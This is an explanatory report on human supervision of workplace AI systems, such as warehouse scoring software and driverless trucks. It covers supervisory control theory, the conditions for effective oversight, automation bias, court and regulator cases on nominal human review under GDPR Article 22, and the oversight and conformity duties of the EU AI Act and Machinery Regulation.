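# Human supervision of AI at work: what supervisors and workers need to understand, and how conformity is assessed

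## What is human supervision of workplace AI, and what is a conformity assessment?

Human supervision of workplace AI means that people watch the AI systems an employer uses, judge their output, and step in when something goes wrong. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, hand out tasks, score performance and drive machines. In a conformity assessment, a maker must show that a product meets the legal requirements for products of its kind before it goes on sale. Sometimes an independent inspector is involved.

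Human supervision and conformity assessment are connected because supervision depends on a system's design. A person can stop a machine only if it has a working stop control, and can question a score only if the software shows what went into it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that human oversight is possible, and to demonstrate this before sale.

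The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Someone who receives a weekly report on a system but cannot change anything does not meet this definition. People can also examine a system before its launch or audit it afterwards, but the EDPS considers live oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where a system could do serious harm and lighter ones elsewhere.

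### AI that decides about workers, and AI that works beside them

Some workplace AI systems produce decisions about workers, such as who gets an interview, who does which task, and whose performance counts as poor. These systems can deprive someone of pay or a job, or treat one group of workers worse than another, and the harm may go unnoticed for months. Other systems, such as robot arms and driverless vehicles, act physically in the workplace and can cause injuries, such as a foot crushed by a vehicle.

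A warehouse might run both. Software assigns each picker (a worker who collects goods from the shelves) the next item to fetch. It also records how long each pick takes and turns the times into a weekly score, which a team leader uses when deciding on bonuses and warnings. In the same aisles, eight driverless trucks carry pallets to the loading doors. A person in a control room, perhaps in another building, watches the trucks on a screen and can stop them.

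The time available for supervision differs greatly between these systems. A team leader who doubts a weekly score has days to look into it before a warning letter goes out. When a picker steps out in front of a truck, nobody in a control room can react fast enough, so the truck's own sensors have to stop it. Task allocation is harder to place because it manages workers, as the score does, but each instruction takes effect within seconds and the software issues thousands of them in a shift. The systems also affect each other. For example, an allocation that sends a picker into a busy truck aisle is a safety matter as well as a management one.

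Several parties share responsibility. The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions it, and sells it under its own name. The provider of the picking software is a software company. Machinery law has a similar role, the *manufacturer*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a machine, or has one made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The definition also covers anyone who builds a machine for their own use, so a warehouse company that assembled its own trucks would take on a manufacturer's duties.

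The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, here the warehouse company. The *supervisor* is the person whose task is to watch a system and who can intervene. The team leader is the supervisor for the scores, and the control-room operator is the supervisor for the trucks. A supervisor in this sense need not outrank or manage anyone. An *affected worker* is a person whose work, pay, safety or job depends in part on a system's output, here every picker. One person can hold two roles. If the company also scored the control-room operator on how fast they cleared alarms, the operator would become an affected worker too and would have a reason to clear alarms without looking at them closely.

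### Supervisory control

Engineers were studying jobs like the control-room operator's decades ago, in power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired a workshop on the subject for the US National Research Council in 1983. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), traces the term *supervisory control* to an analogy with office life. A supervisor gives staff general directives, and they turn these into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

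In the strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer *closes a control loop*, meaning that it measures, acts and measures again without human intervention. For example, a truck's scanner detects a pallet ahead, the onboard computer applies the brakes, the scanner measures the new distance, and the cycle repeats. The workshop report's broader definition also includes computers that condense large amounts of data for display or turn a brief command into detailed actions without such feedback. The picker's weekly score, which reduces thousands of scanner records to one number, resembles the first of these. Under either definition, the supervisor sees and acts through the computer and so depends on it to know what is going on.

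Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions that form a cycle. They call the second one "instruct"; Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls it "teach". For the truck fleet the cycle looks like this:

1. *Plan.* Before the shift, the operator decides which trucks will serve which loading doors, how fast they may drive where people walk, and when they should stop for charging.
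2. *Teach.* The operator enters the plan into the fleet computer as routes, speed limits and closed zones.
3. *Monitor.* While the trucks run, the operator watches whether they behave as intended and makes small corrections, such as a lower speed limit in an aisle with a wet floor. Automatic control continues throughout.
4. *Intervene.* A pallet has fallen and a truck keeps trying to get past it. The operator breaks into the automatic control, halts the truck and gives it another task, or sends a colleague to move it by hand.
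5. *Learn.* Afterwards the operator notices that trucks stopped at the same rack eleven times that week, and changes the next plan.

These functions run at different speeds. The supervisor moves between monitoring and small adjustments almost without delay. New instructions follow an intervention after a somewhat longer interval, and what the supervisor learns affects planning only after a long time. A company that judges its supervisor only by quick reactions will therefore miss a good part of the job.

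Sheridan did not always list five functions. His 1984 paper lists six, because it separates watching the machine run from discovering that it has failed or finished its task. *Automation*, a short undated text by Sheridan, also lists diagnosing problems separately. The longer list has a practical advantage, because a supervisor must notice a fault before intervening, and a job description that mentions only "monitoring" can obscure that step.

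Supervisory control lets one person with one computer serve many machines at once, which is much of its economic appeal. But as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in the system, and the work becomes intermittent and involves more thinking than steering. The operator of eight warehouse trucks will be looking at one of them, or at none, when something happens to another, so the system needs to alert the operator.

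How people and computers divide the work also varies by function. In the nuclear plants of the early 1980s, automatic safeguards responded first to extreme faults, while staff took the follow-up actions and dealt with less threatening failures themselves. The trucks are similar in that onboard sensors handle the emergency stop, and the operator works out why the truck stopped and whether it can safely restart.

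*Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) describes how robots developed from arms that handled nuclear waste under continuous human control into a wide range of machines that incorporate AI and work under human supervisory control. EU machinery law uses a narrower term, *supervisory function*, for the remote, non-permanent surveillance of an autonomous mobile machine through a device that receives information and gives limited orders. This mainly covers monitoring and intervening, and leaves most of the planning and learning for the company to organise.

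For the picking software, different people are likely to carry out the five functions. An operations manager sets the target rate, the provider's engineers adjust the scoring formula, and the team leader sees the result only as a number on a screen. The person who can override a score may not have helped decide what it measures, and may have no way to pass on what they learn from incorrect scores.

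### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often classify human oversight by the person's role in the system's decisions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, names three approaches in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines each of them.

A *human in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The team leader would be in the loop if they had to review every picker's score before it counted. The Commission adds that this is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A system that allocates thousands of tasks per shift is an obvious example.

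With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation, but the system makes individual decisions without them. The control-room operator is on the loop. In everyday use, the phrase often refers only to the monitoring.

A *human in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. In the warehouse, this is management, which could decide that scores may be used to guide training but never to dismiss workers. The human in command can also set how much discretion staff have, or make sure that someone can override a decision.

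A well-run warehouse would probably need all of these approaches together. People would review each score and monitor the trucks, and management would regularly reconsider whether to keep either system. None of the labels guarantees that the person makes any difference. Contributors to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argue that EU technology law keeps inserting humans "in the loop" as safeguards, which risks providing only the appearance of oversight.

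The Commission's 2019 paper also gives a rule of thumb linking supervision to assessment. Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. For example, a truck that must brake before any human can react needs extensive testing before it enters the aisle.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

EU product law divides responsibility for that proof among legislators, standards organisations and makers. Legislators set out what a product must achieve, usually in general terms. For machines, the *essential health and safety requirements* in an annex to the Machinery Regulation govern design and construction. The AI Act sets its own requirements for *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category that covers most systems for recruiting and managing workers, including the picking software.

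Legal requirements can be general. For example, a requirement that a truck be safe around people does not specify how far ahead its scanner must detect them. European standardisation organisations write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request to provide such technical detail. Following these standards is voluntary. However, once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker who does not follow the standard must show by other evidence that the product meets the law.

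For the conformity assessment itself, the maker assembles *technical documentation*, a file with the design, the risk analysis, the test results and other evidence that the product meets the requirements. The maker often carries out the whole assessment alone, which is called *internal control*. In other cases the law requires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the purpose. For machinery, the choice depends largely on the type of product, and the Machinery Regulation lists categories with a serious inherent potential for harm that need special procedures. For the uses of AI that the AI Act lists as high-risk, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, so the provider of the picking software would assess its own product.

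If the outcome is positive, the maker signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and affixes the *CE marking*. With this marking, the maker itself indicates that the product meets the EU rules that provide for it, even where a notified body has taken part, though buyers sometimes mistake it for government approval. Member states may not then block a compliant machine from sale on grounds that the Machinery Regulation already covers. Market surveillance authorities can still check products later and have unsafe ones withdrawn.

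This sequence concerns the product as the maker supplies it. The deployer is largely responsible for how many trucks one operator watches, how tired that operator gets on a night shift, and whether the team leader feels able to overrule a score. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who install or use machines, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

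### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for the warehouse applies yet. The Machinery Regulation will apply first, replacing a 2006 directive. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk employment systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead.

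Because of the postponement, if a provider lawfully puts a type of picking software on the market before the December 2027 date, the high-risk rules will apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

| Rules | Date of application | What they cover in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
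| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The driverless trucks |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk employment systems | 2 December 2027 | The software that allocates tasks and scores pickers |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in the trucks, such as a safety component that detects people |

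## When is a person's control over an AI decision more than a formality?

A recruiter who clicks "confirm" under every rejection that an AI system proposes formally has control over those decisions. But the click has no effect on the outcome if the recruiter would never notice a wrong rejection or could not reverse one. Researchers have tried to define the conditions under which such a person has real control. European courts and regulators have had to decide this in actual disputes, because the legality of some decisions depends on whether a person had real control over them.

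### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It defines a supervisor as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the supervisor can make a difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that an admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, does not count, but an option can count even if it is expensive, like halting a whole production line.

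*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge can be imperfect, and some of it may be social rather than technical. For example, a recruiter who has never thought about why people have career gaps may not see that a score that penalises them disadvantages parents.

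*Self-control* means that the supervisor can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can undermine it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Self-control therefore depends heavily on how an employer designs the work.

*Fitting intentions* means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use all of them to do harm. Conflicting duties are a more common problem. A hiring manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people whose scores look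 weaker.

On this account, anyone who has causal power over a risk, epistemic access to it and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with it, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Competence makes these conditions easier to meet, so it is not a separate condition. Employers can use the conditions to know what to look for in a supervisor, but effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given job.

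*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and divides them between the supervisor's two tasks, monitoring and intervening. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant cues must be available, and the supervisor must detect them and interpret them correctly. Separating these steps makes failures of knowledge easier to diagnose, since a warning that the software never displays needs a different fix from one that the recruiter overlooks. To intervene, the supervisor needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible with the time and resources available. Willingness corresponds to the earlier condition of fitting intentions, while self-control is not listed separately and is treated mostly as a matter of attention.

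The two accounts differ more in what they measure. Sterz and colleagues set out conditions that the supervising person must meet, which an employer could check against a job description. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which requires looking at outcomes. They also divide the work into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer watch patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties.

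The hiring example shows why one layer of oversight is rarely enough. An AI system trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. But the manager reviews files one at a time and would struggle to see a pattern across a group. A technician watches whether scores shift between groups, but would miss one applicant with a bad microphone. A compliance officer judges whether a reported pattern is a fairness problem.

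Neither work is an experiment. Sterz and colleagues say that considerable empirical research is still needed to link particular working conditions to particular requirements, and the 2026 framework uses test cases that its co-authors wrote themselves.

### Eighteen seconds per rejection

A recruiter who confirms 200 AI rejections an hour has an average of 18 seconds (3,600 ÷ 200) to open each file, read it, decide and click.

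Lack of time most obviously limits the recruiter's epistemic access. The recruiter can read a score and perhaps a one-line reason, but hardly a CV and a covering letter. If a proper reading takes three minutes, the recruiter can read 20 files in the hour and must confirm the other 180 unread. The score itself also interferes with the recruiter's judgement. Sterz and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people who see a number first pay more attention to information that agrees with it. Recruiters could counter this by forming their own view before seeing the score, but they don't have enough time.

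Having to explain each override can weaken a person's causal power even when the override button works. Suppose ten of the 200 rejections are wrong, and the employer wants a two-minute written explanation for each override. Ten overrides would take 20 minutes, leaving less than 13 seconds for each of the remaining files. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after overriding a system will sometimes leave an output they doubt unchanged because they can't explain the override well enough.

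Self-control suffers because the work is repetitive and the system is usually right. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated output even when it is wrong, is especially likely with a reliable system, because it then often makes sense to attend to something else. As for intentions, the recruiter may care about fairness and still work to the quota. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the factors that undermine oversight.

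Eighteen seconds is sometimes enough, however. The EDPS notes that judging whether a person's driving breaks the law takes longer than checking that an image shows a person driving. Likewise, a recruiter can confirm within 18 seconds that an applicant for a lorry-driving job has no lorry licence, but cannot judge in that time whether the label "poor cultural fit" is fair. Anyone assessing the arrangement therefore needs to know what the recruiter is meant to judge as well as how long they spend on each file.

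The employer could also send fewer files to the recruiter. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside evaluations that were obviously fair. If 30 doubtful files remained each hour, the recruiter would have two minutes for each, but much would depend on how well the tool sorted them. The recruiter could instead review a sample. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate remedy. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling also raises a legal complication for rejected applicants, because no human is involved in rejections outside the sample.

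### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on *profiling*, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without any human intervention.

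*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the three exceptions that allow an organisation to decide automatically: automation is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

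Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output does not meet this test. Without it, companies could avoid the restriction by hiring someone to approve every decision with a click.

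In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a harder case, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the banks made the decisions.

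The Court held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

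The judgment concerns credit, but its reasoning can extend to hiring. A software company that scores applicants for many employers may itself be taking automated decisions if those employers nearly always follow the scores. How often recruiters depart from a score is therefore important evidence, but it can be ambiguous. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure could mean that officers had stopped thinking for themselves, or that the recommendations were usually good.

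### When reviewers exist only on paper

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in cases brought by ride-hailing drivers, some from Britain and one from Portugal, against Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It told the court that specialists in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that Article 22 therefore did not apply to the decisions.

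The appeal judges disagreed. Uber had not made clear how qualified and knowledgeable its reviewers were, and had produced too little evidence that they had really intervened. The court concluded that their involvement was little more than a purely symbolic act. A company that relies on human review therefore needs to be able to prove it with records of who looked at what and what they were competent to decide, whereas the recruiter with 18 seconds per file would leave little more than a log of clicks.

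The parallel rulings concerned decisions that had no reviewer. The court treated Ola's fraud probability score, Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay, and the way Uber's software matched drivers with passengers as automated decisions. A single ride has little effect on a driver's earnings, but the system that assigns all the rides largely determines them. By the same logic, software that allocates thousands of tasks in a warehouse could fall under Article 22 if the allocation affects pay.

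A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority investigated after complaints from 171 French drivers. It concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human intervened. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds that the decisions were hard to contest because drivers did not know software had made them. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*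 (Stanciuc, 2026). The company has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The Platform Work Directive, a newer EU law on app-based work, also limits automated deactivation.

Dutch guidance gives more detail on what reviewers need to have real control. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on court decisions, research and the AI Act's provisions on oversight. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports the draft position that reviewers need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case warrants it. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a framework with four pillars, under which reviewers must consider all relevant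 factors, including those the algorithm never received. A recruiter who sees only the applicant's score could not do this, however much time they had.

### The British definition

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, but ministers may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

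The same Act lets British employers take fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they process specially protected data such as health information, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Employers must still inform people and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The definition therefore has different consequences in the EU and Britain. If the 18-second review does not count as human involvement, an employer in the EU needs one of the three exceptions to reject applicants this way. A British employer can often lawfully reject applicants automatically, tell them so, and offer a proper review to those who ask, so it has less reason to employ someone to approve the decisions as a formality.

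Most of the British changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until the end of May and planned to publish the final version in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from 13 November, still calls its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

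Dechert reports that the ICO spoke to a selection of employers about recruitment and found that human involvement needed to be more consistent. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks businesses to assess thoroughly how far people are involved, and to be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision rather than only analyse candidates' data. The ICO also expects regular testing for bias, including monthly reviews.

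### How the AI Act divides the work

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without real human involvement. The AI Act instead requires effective oversight of every high-risk system, including those that only advise a human decision-maker. Adding a nominal reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification disregard a person who cannot in practice overturn the output.

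Griesel and Matschak found in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025) that the Commission's 2018 AI strategy did not use the term "human oversight". The Commission's 2020 White Paper listed several forms of it. A person might have to approve an output before it took effect, or be able to revise it afterwards. Designers might also build in limits that made the system hand over to a human in certain conditions.

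The final Act splits responsibility for oversight between provider and deployer. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In recruitment software, a built-in measure might be a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. A measure for the deployer might be a limit of 20 rejections an hour for each reviewer.

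Paragraph 2 of the Act's *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources when it carries out the measures the provider has indicated.

Sterz and colleagues compared the Act with their four conditions and read its requirements for competence, training, authority and support as calling for epistemic access and causal power. The Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do rather than why they do it. An employer could therefore appoint trained recruiters with full authority to override, then pay them by the number of files they close. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but Article 26 sets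 no minimum. If the provider's instructions don't address workload either, the 200-an-hour quota may be difficult to challenge under Article 26 alone.

The split in duties between provider and employer helps show who is responsible for a failure. If the software shows a score without reasons, the provider has made informed review impossible. If the software provides reasons but the quota leaves no time to open them, the employer is responsible. These duties will not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, but Article 22 already applies.

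### What employers should not assume about reviewers

The EDPS paper lists a dozen common assumptions about supervised automated decisions and rejects each of them. Half of them concern a reviewer's own abilities and position:

| Assumption | Why the EDPS rejects it | Its example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers know what to do | Organisations often fail to say when a person should step in | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
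| Reviewers are able to do it | People cannot take over instantly after long periods of watching | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets and company goals shape what people aim for | Australian welfare staff under pressure for volume processed automated debt notices without proper review |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | People fear the consequences of an override, or lack the standing to insist | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm could not change how the regulator used it |
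| Reviewers have the means to override | Interfaces and working conditions can make intervention impractical | Staff in Polish job centres could formally change how an algorithm classified job seekers |
| Automation leaves their judgement unaffected | A recommendation shapes which options people consider | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's assessment of the risk of reoffending |

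The Polish case is the most similar to the recruiter's. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An override that the employer does not want used is much like what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

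These cases show that a formal power to override an AI decision is weak evidence that a person controls it. The EDPS chose them to illustrate failures, so they do not show how often supervision fails.

The EDPS advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and arrange oversight accordingly. This contradicts another assumption on the list, that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. The advice concerns good practice, since the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it fits the Court's approach to SCHUFA's scores. The EDPS also says that oversight cannot make up for a poor system. A company that expects its reviewers to catch errors may test its software less thoroughly, and some errors will be too subtle for anyone to spot in a single file.

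One remedy it discusses is the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person also examines a decision. The two can work in sequence, or separately without knowing each other's answer, which prevents one judgement from influencing the other. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through their hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

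### Does the supervisor only absorb the blame?

Some critics think nominal supervisors serve to take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

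The EDPS's list includes a well-known example, the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators faulted the distracted safety driver, but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly responsible, because the brakes worked and the driver had chosen to watch a television programme. But Uber had designed a job that demanded long periods of passive watching, which people do badly.

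Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, reviewed 41 policies from around the world and argued that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, because people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. Sterz and colleagues report that he wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

One reply is that the objection applies to bad oversight, which the four conditions help to identify. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for a risk only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. On this view, a recruiter who could not have known that a rejection was wrong is not to blame for confirming it. Responsibility can also be shared, so an employer who knew about the quota and could have changed it would be responsible too. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating this moral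 responsibility with legal liability.

The EDPS focuses on the organisation, arguing that after a failure, investigators should examine the alerts, procedures and workload before they ask why the person at the screen did not stop it. The paper also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers and their employers will sometimes make mistakes or serve their own interests. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate people through supervisory roles, publish the results of tests of how well the oversight works, and accept challenges in court.

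The law already places some of the responsibility for inadequate review on companies. In the Amsterdam case, Uber bore the consequences, not its staff in Kraków, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose their duties on providers and deployers. But these rules govern what companies owe to regulators and to the people affected by a decision, so they do not stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter who confirmed a wrongful rejection in 18 seconds. The recruiter would have to look to national employment law for that protection.

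## What must a supervisor understand about an AI system?

A team leader who sees a picker's weekly score fall from 81 to 62 has to judge whether the picker slowed down or the software measured something wrongly. Sterz and colleagues call the knowledge needed for this judgment epistemic access. The AI Act lists what a supervisor must be able to understand, and decades of research on pilots and plant operators describe how people develop that kind of understanding. A common way to convey it is to show an explanation beside each output. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, explanations often led people to agree with a system more but seldom made them clearly better at noticing its errors.

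### The points of Article 14(4)

Paragraph 4 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to supply a high-risk system to the employer in a form that enables supervisors to do certain things, including understand the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". The software company must therefore make it possible for the team leader to understand the scoring software, but this paragraph does not require the team leader to understand it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act specifies little about how the technical design should achieve this.

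**Capacities and limitations.** The picking software measures the time between two scans and has no information about what happened during it. The team leader would need to know that a score falls when goods are heavy, an aisle is blocked or a picker spends five minutes helping a colleague. They would also need to know how many picks make a score reliable, since a picker who worked one short shift may get a low score by chance.

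**Signs of malfunction.** The same point of the Act covers detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which requires knowing what normal performance looks like. A 19-point drop in one picker's score has many possible causes, but if the scores of everyone who used the same batch of scanners drop by 19 points, the scanners are the likely cause. The team leader also has to know whom to tell.

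**Automation bias.** Supervisors must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the output, but being aware of a bias does not remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests more practical measures, such as having people judge a case before they see the recommendation, showing a range instead of a single number, and auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the system. It also recommends asking for a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, so that overriding is not the only choice that takes extra effort.

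A team leader who sees a score of 62 from an AI system has to know what it measures. It could be a percentage of the target rate, a rank among colleagues or an estimated probability of missing the target, and each would call for a different response. The team leader also has to know whether the difference between 62 and 65 means anything.

**When to override.** Under the Act, a supervisor can choose not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. In the warehouse, a team leader might assess a worker's week without the software, ignore a score, replace it, or withdraw a warning it led to. The team leader needs to know which of these the software and the employer allow, and whether the bonus calculation still uses the old score after they change it.

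A supervisor must know how to stop the system, which must have a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping scoring software puts nobody in physical danger, but it can still do damage if the software records zeros for the missing days. The team leader would have to know what happens to half-finished scores and how the company will calculate bonuses in the meantime.

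### What the instructions for use must supply

Much of this knowledge has to come from the provider. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and lists their minimum contents. Set against the points above, the list is uneven:

| What the supervisor needs | What the instructions must contain | What the employer still has to add |
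|---|---|---|
| Capacities and limitations | The intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, and known circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks; when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people | How well the software works in this warehouse |
| Signs of malfunction | The expected accuracy, maintenance and updates, and any changes planned in advance; where relevant, how to read the logs | What a normal week looks like here |
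| Automation bias | No item by name, only the oversight measures in general | Enough time, and a routine for forming a view first |
| Interpretation | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output and the system's ability to explain it; technical aids to interpretation | How much a score counts towards bonuses and warnings |
| Override | The oversight measures | Who may override, and what follows |
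| Stop | The oversight measures | How work and pay continue without the software |

Phrases such as "when appropriate" give the provider some discretion, so a software company might decide that separate accuracy figures for older pickers are not appropriate. The instructions also go to the employer, and Article 13 does not require anyone to pass them on to the team leader in a usable form. That falls to the employer under Article 26.

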